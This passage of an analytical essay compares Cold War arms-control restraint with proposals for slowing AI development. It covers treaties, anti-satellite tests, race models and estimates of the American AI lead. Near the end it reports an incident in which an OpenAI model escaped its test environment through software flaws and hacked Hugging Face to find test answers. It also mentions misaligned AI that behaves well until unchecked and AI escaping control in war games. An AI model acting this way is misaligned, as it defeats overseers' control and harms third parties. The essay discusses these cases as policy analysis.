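| China, January 2007 | about 860 km | more than 3,000 trackable pieces, most of which will stay up for decades |
| United States, February 2008 | about 250 km | almost nothing long-lasting |
| India, March 2019 | about 280 km | hundreds of pieces, with one trackable piece left in April 2022 |
| Russia, November 2021 | about 480 km | more than 1,500 trackable pieces |

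The height of a test matters because the thin upper atmosphere slows low debris until it falls and burns up, but slows higher debris much less. The Russian test forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to shelter in their capsules.

The American government said it destroyed its broken-down satellite to stop toxic fuel from reaching the ground. It used a ship-based missile designed for missile defence, showing that it did not need a dedicated ASAT to shoot down a satellite in low orbit. Hitting a satellite can be easier than hitting a warhead, because satellites follow predictable paths and do not release decoys. A missile that can carry its payload 2,000 km across the Earth can lift it to a height of about 1,000 km, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026).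 The United States can therefore give up dedicated ASATs and still be able to shoot down satellites in low orbit, as long as it has missile defences.

### Had restraint failed?

In 2013 a Chinese rocket climbed to more than 30,000 km, close to the orbit of the satellites that warn the United States of nuclear attack. The Pentagon thought it was probably a weapons test. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and that summer an American review concluded that the attempt to encourage reciprocal restraint in space had failed. It advised that the United States should no longer treat space as a sanctuary for its most important satellites.

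The review was right that American restraint had not stopped China and Russia from developing weapons. But Gallagher and Sankaran question how seriously the United States had tried restraint. They find no public sign that American officials discussed in detail with China what each side should refrain from doing. Outsiders also could not tell whether the Pentagon had given up its own offensive projects or only moved them into the secret budget.

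In 2016 the United States and China worked on a joint promise not to create long-lasting debris. China was slow to agree, partly because it wanted limits on American missile defence in return. By the time it was ready, Donald Trump was president, and his administration turned down the promise, even though it was a chance to get the restraint Washington had been asking for.

Christopher Ford's paper gives the official case against going further. It argues that nobody can define a space weapon, because anything that can manoeuvre in orbit can ram something else, and a satellite that repairs others could also disable them. These are serious objections to a ban on space weapons, but not to a ban on destroying satellites in tests. A ban on such tests doesn't require a definition of a weapon, and a country that broke it couldn't hide the debris.

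Some evidence suggests that countries have been reluctant to carry out these tests. China has not destroyed another satellite since 2007, and Russia tested its missile eight times from 2015 without hitting a satellite before it destroyed one in 2021. No country has deliberately destroyed another country's satellite. Fear of retaliation could explain the lack of such attacks just as well as a norm could, but the record is better than the review's verdict suggests.

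### What the pledge of 2022 covers

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris committed the United States "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". A direct-ascent missile flies straight up to its target without first going into orbit. The pledge therefore leaves the United States free to:

- develop such missiles and put them into service
- test them against an empty point in space
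- use them in a war
- build and test other ASATs, such as jammers, lasers and weapons in orbit.

Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, point out that the pledge mostly put into words what the United States had been doing since 2008. They also think other weapons would be more useful to the country, because destroying a satellite with a missile is easy to trace and the damage is impossible to control. The United States has so many satellites that it has an unusual amount to lose from debris, so its dependence on them explains the pledge better than it explains some of the earlier decisions.

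That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all countries to refrain from such tests. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. About three dozen countries have now made the pledge, but most of them had never tested such a weapon. The pledge mainly restricts weapons that Russia and China want. They favor a treaty banning weapons in orbit, which would stop the interceptors the United States plans for Golden Dome but let Russia and China keep their ground-based missiles.

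### Weapons in orbit

The pledge was still in place in the autumn of 2026, and the United States has not destroyed a satellite since 2008. But the pledge is not legally binding, and any president could drop it. Two resolutions supporting it lapsed in Congress, and nobody has since introduced a bill to make it law, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*. In July 2026 American diplomats gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, and the pledge was not among them.

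The competition has moved to weapons that the pledge does not cover. On 14 September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons", the first time it had admitted having weapons in space. He did not explain what they do. West's *U.S. Weapons in Orbit* (2026) notes that in American doctrine "space control" includes attacking an enemy's satellites as well as defending one's own. Putting these weapons in orbit did not break the pledge or, if they are not nuclear, the Outer Space Treaty. Russia's foreign ministry said the announcement threatened long-term stability in space, according to The Straits Times' *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences* (2026).

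China had also moved toward weapons in orbit, despite campaigning for years to ban them. In October 2026 one of its satellites fired an interceptor, apparently at a missile launched from Earth. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, confirmed the test on 5 December and accused China of trying to hide it. It is unclear whether the interceptor worked, but the test reportedly left no dangerous debris. On 1 December, when reporters asked Trump about the test, he replied, "We test weapons in space", and added that the United States was well ahead of both China and Russia.

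## What researchers have concluded from the cases

The table answers the six questions for eleven American decisions.

| Decision | Size of the lead | What the United States gave up | Substitute | Hedge | What the rival did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not using atomic bombs after Nagasaki, from 1945 | 49 months, though the CIA expected several more years | Use and, until the Korean War, military custody | Weak, since the Red Army was far larger | A growing stockpile | Built its own bomb at full speed | Unbroken so far |
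| Baruch Plan, 1946–48 | The same, though Groves expected up to 20 years | Nothing, because Moscow refused | None | Continued bomb production | Refused and kept building | Never began |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | About three years, though officials feared they had no lead | Nothing | Atomic bombs | Not needed | Built its own | Never began |
| Nuclear test pause, 1958–61 | Better designs and over twice as many tests | All nuclear tests | Existing weapons | Laboratory work | Paused too, then resumed first | 34 months |
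| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Ahead, according to McNamara | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Readiness to resume | Accepted the same limits | Over 60 years |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | None clear | Deployment | Long-range missiles | Anti-satellite weapons in the Pacific | No known deployment | 59 years |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Unknown | The whole class of weapons | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Defensive research | Signed a ban, then secretly expanded | 57 years |
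| Multiple warheads, 1969–70 | About five years in testing | Nothing | More single-warhead missiles | Not needed | Rejected the American terms and built its own | Never began |
| Missile defence, 1972 | Ahead in technology, behind in deployment | A nationwide defence | The threat of retaliation | One permitted site, and research | Kept Moscow's defence and built an illegal radar | 30 years |
| Anti-satellite tests, 1985–88 | A better weapon than the Soviet one, but less ready | Tests against objects in space, then the weapon itself | Little need for one, according to the head of the navy | Some research | Had already stopped testing | 22 years until the next satellite it destroyed |
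| Destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | None clear | Tests that destroy satellites | Jammers, lasers and weapons in orbit | Missile defence interceptors | Russia and China did not join | Four years so far |

Three of these decisions produced no restraint, and in most of the others the United States gave up something it could replace. Only the test pause and the congressional ban on anti-satellite tests completely stopped American engineers from testing working weapons that the Pentagon wanted.

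### No restraint without a substitute?

The most sceptical conclusion comes from Emery-Xu and colleagues, who find no clear example of great powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They argue that three treaties that seem to be exceptions do not qualify.

Some researchers argue that biological weapons added little to what nuclear weapons could already do. British analysts at the time called the extra deterrent effect "negligible". The Outer Space Treaty kept nuclear weapons out of orbit, where few officials wanted them, and did not restrict research. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences that would not have changed the balance between the superpowers, and the United States withdrew once the technology began to look workable.

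The argument depends on what happens if a rival cheats. Emery-Xu and colleagues ask how long a violation would stay hidden, how soon it would give the cheat an advantage, and whether others could stop it in time. Put as a formula, a limit is safe when

*d* + *r* < *b*

where *d* is the time needed to detect cheating, *r* the time needed to respond and *b* the time the cheat needs for a decisive breakout. If detection takes four months and a response takes six, the limit is safe against a rival who needs a year, but not against one who needs eight months.

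Detecting cheating in time matters much less when a state has a substitute for the weapon it gave up, because it can rely on the substitute if it discovers the cheating too late. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological programme 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The delay was dangerous, but the United States could still deter an attack with its nuclear weapons.

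### How well the claim holds up

The argument that states give up weapons they already doubt are useful is strongest for biological weapons, because British and American officials had such doubts before giving them up. It also fits nuclear weapons in orbit, which Eisenhower's science adviser had dismissed years before the treaty that banned them.

Missile defence fits less well, because the ABM Treaty also restricted the development of space-based defences, and the United States withdrew from the treaty before it had a reliable defence.

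The 1958 test pause also counts against the sceptics' view. For 34 months both superpowers gave up the only sure way to confirm that a new nuclear design worked. Emery-Xu and colleagues could reply that existing bombs were a substitute for new ones, but by that standard almost any halt to development leaves a state with a substitute.

They also claim that great powers have never accepted a verified limit of the kind AI might need, citing a list of arms control treaties since 1868. But the list includes the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, both of which brought foreign inspectors into the United States and Russia. Under the missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. They also describe the 2010 New START treaty as relying on remote monitoring, although it allowed each side up to 18 inspections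 a year, and they leave out the 1963 test ban.

These omissions weaken the claim about inspection more than the claim about substitutes. Great powers have accepted inspections, but for weapons they could manage without. The superpowers could replace intermediate-range missiles with missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft, and they had other ways to achieve what chemical weapons could.

Having a substitute for a new weapon does not guarantee that a state will forgo it. The United States built hydrogen bombs although atomic bombs could have served most of their purposes, and it built MIRVs (missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads) although more single-warhead missiles could have served many of theirs. In both cases, officials expected the new weapon to deliver more destruction for the money, and they expected the Soviet Union to build it whatever the United States did.

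### The Washington Naval Treaty

The hardest case for the sceptics predates the nuclear age. In 1921 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) were the main measure of naval power. Congress had authorised sixteen new ones in 1916. If the United States had finished them, it could have overtaken Britain, which had the world's largest navy but was short of money after the First World War.

On 12 November 1921 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, 15 of them still under construction. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. The treaty, signed the following February, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000. It stopped most new construction for ten years and limited future ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The United States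 finished three of its sixteen new ships, turned two into aircraft carriers and scrapped or sank the other eleven.

When the Washington Naval Treaty was signed in 1922, no navy was confident that it had a substitute for capital ships. American aircraft had sunk a former German battleship in a trial the year before, but most admirals still expected heavy guns to decide a war at sea. The treaty restrained technology as well as the number of ships. Britain, for example, cancelled four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons each that it had just ordered.

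The United States gave up less than it seemed to under the Washington Naval Treaty. It did not yet have the lead it was giving up, and Congress was increasingly unwilling to pay for the ships needed to gain it. Nixon was in a similar position when he traded away most of his missile defence sites. The United States also kept 18 older or newly finished capital ships, so no rival could leave it defenceless by cheating.

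Emery-Xu and colleagues record that the treaty had no verification provision, but it hardly needed one. A capital ship took years to build in a large shipyard, so *b* was long and *d* was short in the formula, and the other countries would probably have noticed a new ship in time to respond.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not limit the number of smaller warships, so the navies began to compete in cruisers. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*. Japan walked out of the next conference in 1936, and the limits on battleships expired at the end of that year.

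Washington therefore disproves a broad version of the sceptical claim. A great power did give up a coming advantage in its most important weapon, without a substitute it trusted. It does not disprove a narrower version about new technologies, because governments in 1922 knew what battleships could do and could count them. Sorting the decisions by whether the United States had a substitute gives this picture:

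| | Accepted a limit | Did not accept a limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Had a substitute, or little need of one** | Test pause, 1963 test ban, nuclear weapons in orbit, biological weapons, missile defence, both limits on anti-satellite tests | Hydrogen bomb, multiple warheads |
| **Had no clear substitute** | Capital ships in 1922 | Atomic bomb in 1946, except on terms Moscow refused |

### Why leaders seldom agree in time

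A leading state may also refuse a limit because it wants to keep its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect limits to be easiest to agree on before any country pulls far ahead, because it is hard to offer a clear leader enough in return. They add that leaders can be too attached to an advantage to accept the facts, and cite Truman's insistence that the Soviets would "never" build a bomb.

Canfil (2019) argues in *Controlling Tomorrow* that secrecy makes the problem worse. States hide their research so that rivals cannot copy it, but this also makes it hard to tell who is ahead. By the time a leader learns that a rival is close behind, the weapon usually exists or is about to. Canfil concludes that controlling a technology in advance appeals only to unusually far-sighted states that suspect their lead will be short. He tests the theory on weather weapons, seabed missile launchers and agreements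 since 1850.

The atomic monopoly fits this theory well, since the Acheson-Lilienthal report predicted that it would fade and Groves did not. But a short lead can also have the opposite effect, as when the United States rushed to build the hydrogen bomb. A government that expects its rival to catch up has a reason to negotiate only if it also thinks the rival might keep a bargain.

The effect of a limit also depends on its type. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that limits bring competitors level. A cap that the leader has already reached does this, because the rival can keep advancing until it reaches the cap too. But a joint halt, like the test pause, keeps the leader ahead.

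Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not see such a plan as fair. Their work is one of 43 that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, all of which draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

The Washington treaty partly avoided this difficulty because Japan, the weaker side, accepted a smaller fleet in return for a promise by the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

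### Weapons that nobody built

Maas is more hopeful because he thinks many cases of restraint go unnoticed, since the designs involved have been forgotten. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he judges the record imperfect but better than one would predict from rational self-interest, and often better than people expected at the time.

In one of his examples, England went without mechanical sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. In others, Japan's Tokugawa rulers kept a ban on firearms for 250 years, and the United States dropped nuclear-powered aircraft, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. Some of his cases of delay did not involve restraint. Weavers, for example, worked without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it.

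Several of the military examples also had substitutes. Engineers ran the cruise missile's nuclear engine successfully in 1964, but ballistic missiles were faster and did not spread radiation over the countries they crossed. The United States put the copper needles into orbit in 1963, but communications satellites soon worked better. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, whose protection was their main substitute for a bomb.

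Maas and the sceptics can both be right, because governments abandon many weapons, but mostly ones they can replace. Maas doubts that the historical record transfers easily to AI. Unilateral restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to develop, made no money during development, belonged to a single institution or repelled the public. He finds these conditions weak or missing in AI.

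AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a stricter test, looking for people or organisations that gave up a valuable technology because it would harm others. Few American decisions meet it. Nixon's officials gave up biological weapons mainly because they saw little use for them, and the 2022 pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests helps to protect American satellites from debris. Truman's refusal to drop more atomic bombs comes closest, although he kept the weapons. He would have met the test if he had followed the advice of the 1949 advisory committee's majority not to develop the hydrogen bomb.

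This test may be too strict for AI. A government that thought it might lose control of its own AI system would have a selfish reason to slow down, as Fudenberg and Koh assume in their model.

### How much eleven decisions can prove

Eleven decisions are a small sample, and they are not independent. Nearly all of them concern the same two countries, and some of the same people were involved in more than one. DuBridge argued about hydrogen bombs in 1949 and biological weapons in 1969, and Killian supported freezing an American lead in both 1958 and 1970. A pattern across the cases could therefore reflect how a few advisers thought rather than how leading states generally behave.

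There is even less evidence about weapons without substitutes. Among the eleven decisions, the atomic bomb in 1946 is the only clear opportunity to limit such a weapon, so the lack of precedents is weak evidence of how often governments would agree. If great powers would accept such a limit 30% of the time, there would still be a 34% chance (0.7³) of finding no example in three opportunities, and a 3% chance in ten.

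These decisions are also famous ones that historians had reasons to study. Maas's point about forgotten weapons suggests that relying on famous cases makes restraint look rarer than it is. But secret cheating is also easy to miss, which makes restraint look more successful than it is. For example, a study written in 1975 could have listed biological weapons as a case of successful restraint by both sides.

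Most of the decisions had several causes, any one of which might have been enough. Nixon, for example, had several reasons to give up biological weapons in 1969, and no one can test whether he would have decided differently without the nerve gas scandals. A list of the conditions present at each decision therefore doesn't show which of them mattered.

Hindsight is a further problem, because people often judge a weapon's usefulness after a government has given it up. Emery-Xu and colleagues support the view that missile defence would not have changed the strategic balance with an article that the historian Lawrence Freedman published in 2022, fifty years after the ABM Treaty. Their evidence on biological weapons is better because it dates from the time of the decision. The sacrifice of battleships in 1922 now looks small because aircraft carriers had replaced them by the end of the Second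 World War, but Hughes could not have known that would happen.

The experts who explained these decisions sometimes had a stake in them. In *Strange Stability* (2026), the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson describes a "doctrine of development without deployment" that funded a great deal of Cold War science. Experts at universities and think tanks advised the government and campaigned publicly for arms control while working privately for weapons makers. Limits on deployment alone suited them because their research could continue. This may help explain why so many agreements left laboratory research unrestricted, though it does not make the experts' arguments wrong.

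### Do nuclear analogies mislead AI policy?

In 2026 scholars argued about whether any of this history should guide decisions on AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article in War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She cites a US commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

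Gibbons compares AI with nuclear weapons on control, safety and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. On control, she finds the comparison useful in one respect, because an American president can order a nuclear attack alone and the head of an AI company can make a decision that eventually harms millions of people. But the harm from AI can come later, when other people misuse a model that the company has released, and no nuclear power has released its weapons to the public. Gibbons rejects the analogy but not a slowdown, since she wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of AI.

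Some arms control specialists think their field can help before AI reaches its most dangerous stage. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that AI companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules. Releasing a model can directly affect the risk from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to Arms Control Today, which published the article, the initiative's organisers want governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together while they still can.

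The Cold War record on acting early is mixed. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had put them there. They did not stop the hydrogen bomb or MIRVs, although advisers in Washington proposed a test ban on each while there was still time to stop it. Acting early made limits easier to verify but did not make the leading state want them.

Another objection is that people find historical analogies reassuring. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, points out that the usual analogies end well, since the superpowers managed the nuclear arms race and the West won the Cold War. The warning is fair for treaties that survived partly by luck. But nuclear history can support a pessimistic forecast too. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, compares the scientists who built the atomic bomb with today's AI developers and concludes that someone will very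 probably build superintelligence if it is possible.

Hatz gives the best defence of comparing AI with nuclear weapons. She argues that nuclear history is useful even if AI does not resemble a bomb, because it offers concepts for thinking about rivalry, warnings about what failed and evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously. She also warns that AI is developing so quickly that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers have finished studying it.

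The nuclear comparison is most useful for studying how governments behave. American officials misjudged their lead over the Soviet Union in 1948 and again in 1952, for reasons that were not specific to nuclear technology. The comparison is a much weaker guide to inspecting software or controlling private companies, because the nuclear programmes involved no close equivalent of either.

LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. American domestic politics produced some of the strongest restraint in these cases, including the end of the anti-satellite tests in the 1980s.

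## AI safety plans that depend on a state spending its lead

Several AI safety researchers have published plans in which whoever is ahead slows down before building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task. In some of the plans, the United States or one American company uses its lead to do safety work. In others, the United States and China slow down together, because their authors think the American lead is too short to be much use. By public measures, that lead is between three and seven months.

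### From ten years to almost nothing

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ranked the plans by how much political will they need. A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and, at worst, could take control away from people.

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation gives researchers ten years for safety work while AI advances slowly.
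- **Plan B:** the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety work.
- **Plan C:** the leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months, then hands the remaining work to AI systems that it hopes are safe.
- **Plan D:** the company offers little support, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.
- **Plan E:** almost nobody makes an effort.

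Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The extra time can't explain the whole difference, because a world that could cooperate for ten years would probably be more careful in other ways too. Greenblatt still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

Plan B comes closest to a government spending its lead, but the government must first have or create a lead of one to three years.

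### A deal in place of a lead

Greenblatt and five co-authors also wrote *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It reuses the letters for different plans. In its Plan C, the United States slows down by a few months at most, so that it still beats China. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI. The authors prefer their Plan A, in which the two countries make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

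The deal depends on tracking computer chips. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides could audit. Only a few companies can design or make such chips, and the scenario estimates that governments could find 98.5% of those already in use. As with uranium in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, nobody can do the dangerous work without the chips.

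Both countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems to work on safety.

AI companies would also publish their research, so dozens of firms around the world could catch up and the United States would give up its lead completely. China, which is now behind, would be guaranteed parity, whereas in several Cold War talks the Soviet Union would have had to accept staying behind. But that guarantee makes it harder to win support for the deal in Washington.

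Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and another of the authors, discussed the politics in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks China's leaders have little reason to sign because they currently expect to win in the long run, but they might change their minds if they decided that America's advantage in computing power would keep them behind. He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. In the scenario's other branches, talks fail because Washington refuses to let China verify American compliance, whereas in 1946 the rival, the Soviet Union, resisted inspection.

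The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He told Axios in *First look* (2026) that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good". The scenario assumes that the American government makes wise choices and describes what would follow, so it is not evidence of whether a government would choose restraint. In *AI 2040*, the authors say they do not expect the winner of a race to slow down unilaterally.

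Another proposal goes further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that such an AI could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

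- Nobody could train an AI system using more than 10²⁴ calculations.
- Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.
- Governments would restrict research into better training methods. The authors think they could enforce this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills.

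Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Their treaty would let people keep using existing AI but stop anyone from training a larger system. It would therefore tend to freeze the American lead, whereas *AI 2040* would erase it. China would share control of the council that ran the agreement but would have to accept staying behind in AI.

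### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

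Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader chooses

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is the gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up.

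If full precautions would delay a team by ten months, a three-month lead is a gap of 0.3. If enmity is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the follower lets it win, the follower can expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. To win itself, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.2, which would also be worth about 0.2, so it would gain nothing. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. That is better than the 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 it would get from losing, so it would lower its safety level and overtake the leader.

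| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 3 months | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 months | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 6 months | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |

Halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. In the second row, the leader also spends five months on precautions, with a lead of only three months, because the follower would rather spend two months on its own precautions than win recklessly. At maximum enmity the follower would take no precautions, so the leader can spend exactly as long on them as its lead.

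Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the working above shows that the follower's enmity is what limits the leader. An American government that wanted time for safety would therefore need to consider how much China feared an American victory, as well as its own fear of a Chinese one. A credible promise to share the benefits could give the government as much time as a longer lead would.

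The model also poses a problem for plans that rely on openness, because teams that know they are close take more risks. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows how capable either team is and 67% if everyone does. With five teams that know one another's capabilities, it rises to 83%. This does not refute *AI 2040*, since the model describes a race without an agreement, and an agreement needs openness for verification. But if the deal collapsed, dozens of companies would know they were closely matched.

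### How long is the American lead?

The best open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Researchers can test them directly against the best American models, so the gap between the two is a convenient stand-in for the American lead.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of an open-weight model from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

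The gap is wider in some fields. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on computer security, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own tests and slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

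These figures depend heavily on when companies release their models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, only because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29 days.

Unreleased models blur the picture further. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The correction is simple in principle:

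true lead = measured lead + leader's delay before release − rival's delay before release

Outsiders rarely know how long a company keeps a model to itself before releasing it, so a lead measured by release dates can be wrong. If an American company waits four months and a Chinese company waits one, a measured lead of three months is actually six. If the delays are reversed, there is no lead.

The measure is also backward-looking, since it shows how long ago the United States was where China is now. The lead is the time China still needs to reach the current American position, which could be longer because China has much less computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%.

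Even seven months is short compared with the 49 months between the first American and Soviet atomic tests. It matches Greenblatt's Plan C but falls well short of the one to three years in his Plan B. If China keeps a steady pace, a leader that slows to half speed will use up a four-month lead in eight months. A government that wanted a long, deep slowdown would have to gain time in other ways, by using its advantage in computing power, holding China back or making a deal.

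### A danger to the country that builds it

Nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode on their owner, but Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions advanced AI systems are more likely than not to turn on the people who built them. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he points to a recent incident at OpenAI. A model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test.

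If Kokotajlo is right, the leading state has a selfish reason to slow down that Truman and Nixon lacked, and that reason holds regardless of what its rival does. This favours restraint, even unilateral restraint.

But a pause does not protect the leader from a disaster in its rival's laboratory. An official who fears AI and distrusts China could conclude that the United States must build advanced AI first and be more careful. The danger may also be hard to see, because a capable misaligned system could behave well until it no longer had to. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games on AI. In a fair number, the players for the United States and China agreed to a drastic joint shutdown, but usually too late, for instance after a superintelligent AI had escaped control.

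Legislators and voters have another reason to want limits on superintelligence. A president can't easily use nuclear weapons against domestic opponents, but could use superintelligence against them. A president who expected to control the system might oppose limits for the same reason.

### Companies and their customers

The American government owned the earlier weapons or paid for their development, so Truman could refuse to hand over the bombs and Carlucci could cancel a missile. AI belongs to private companies, which compete with one another as well as with China.

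A company that slows down alone loses ground to its American rivals first, so Greenblatt's Plan C works only if one company is well ahead of all the others. A government rule binding every American company would remove that problem. But private ownership probably makes restraint harder overall, because the government now needs a law or an agreement when it once needed only an order. Kokotajlo wants Congress to give the government explicit power to stop dangerous development, with a court or a committee to check how the president uses it.

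AI's civilian value is a stronger argument against restraint. Civilians lost nothing when Teller's ten-gigaton bomb went unbuilt, but Kokotajlo estimates that AI able to automate the whole economy could earn about $40 trillion a year. Alexander worries that a long delay would leave people exposed to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics.

How strong this objection is depends on where the limit falls. The draft treaty would leave current AI in use and exempt narrow systems such as self-driving cars. In *AI 2040* the pause comes so late that economic output is doubling about once a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs. Those forecasts are extreme and come from the plan's advocates, but people could get a great deal of value from AI without building superintelligence soon.

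AI's civilian value also gives the leader something to trade. Under *AI 2040*, other countries that follow the rules get access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. But the same chips can run models for customers or train a new one, much as reactors could produce either power or bomb material. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to tell how they were being used.

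### Giving something up, or waiting for it?

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that great powers mainly give up weapons they can replace. If they are right, superintelligence seems like the technology states would be least likely to give up, because it has no substitute. A country without it might no longer be able to deter a rival that had it, even with nuclear weapons.

However, these plans ask both the leader and its rival to delay building superintelligence. The leader needs a substitute only if the rival can cheat and win before anyone responds. Alexander reports that *AI 2040* estimates China might hide about 1.5% of its computing power, and that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, a government that discovered the cheating after two years would still have plenty of time to act.

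The estimate probably won't stay accurate, because chips and training methods improve every year, making a hidden stock of chips more dangerous. Alexander therefore thinks the countries should aim to finish their safety work within a decade or two.

### Fast progress and a fast restart

Rapid progress is in one respect a reason not to spend a lead, because it makes leads shorter and mistakes more serious. In 1948 the United States could misjudge its lead by years and still be ahead, but an error of four months could wipe out the whole American lead in AI.

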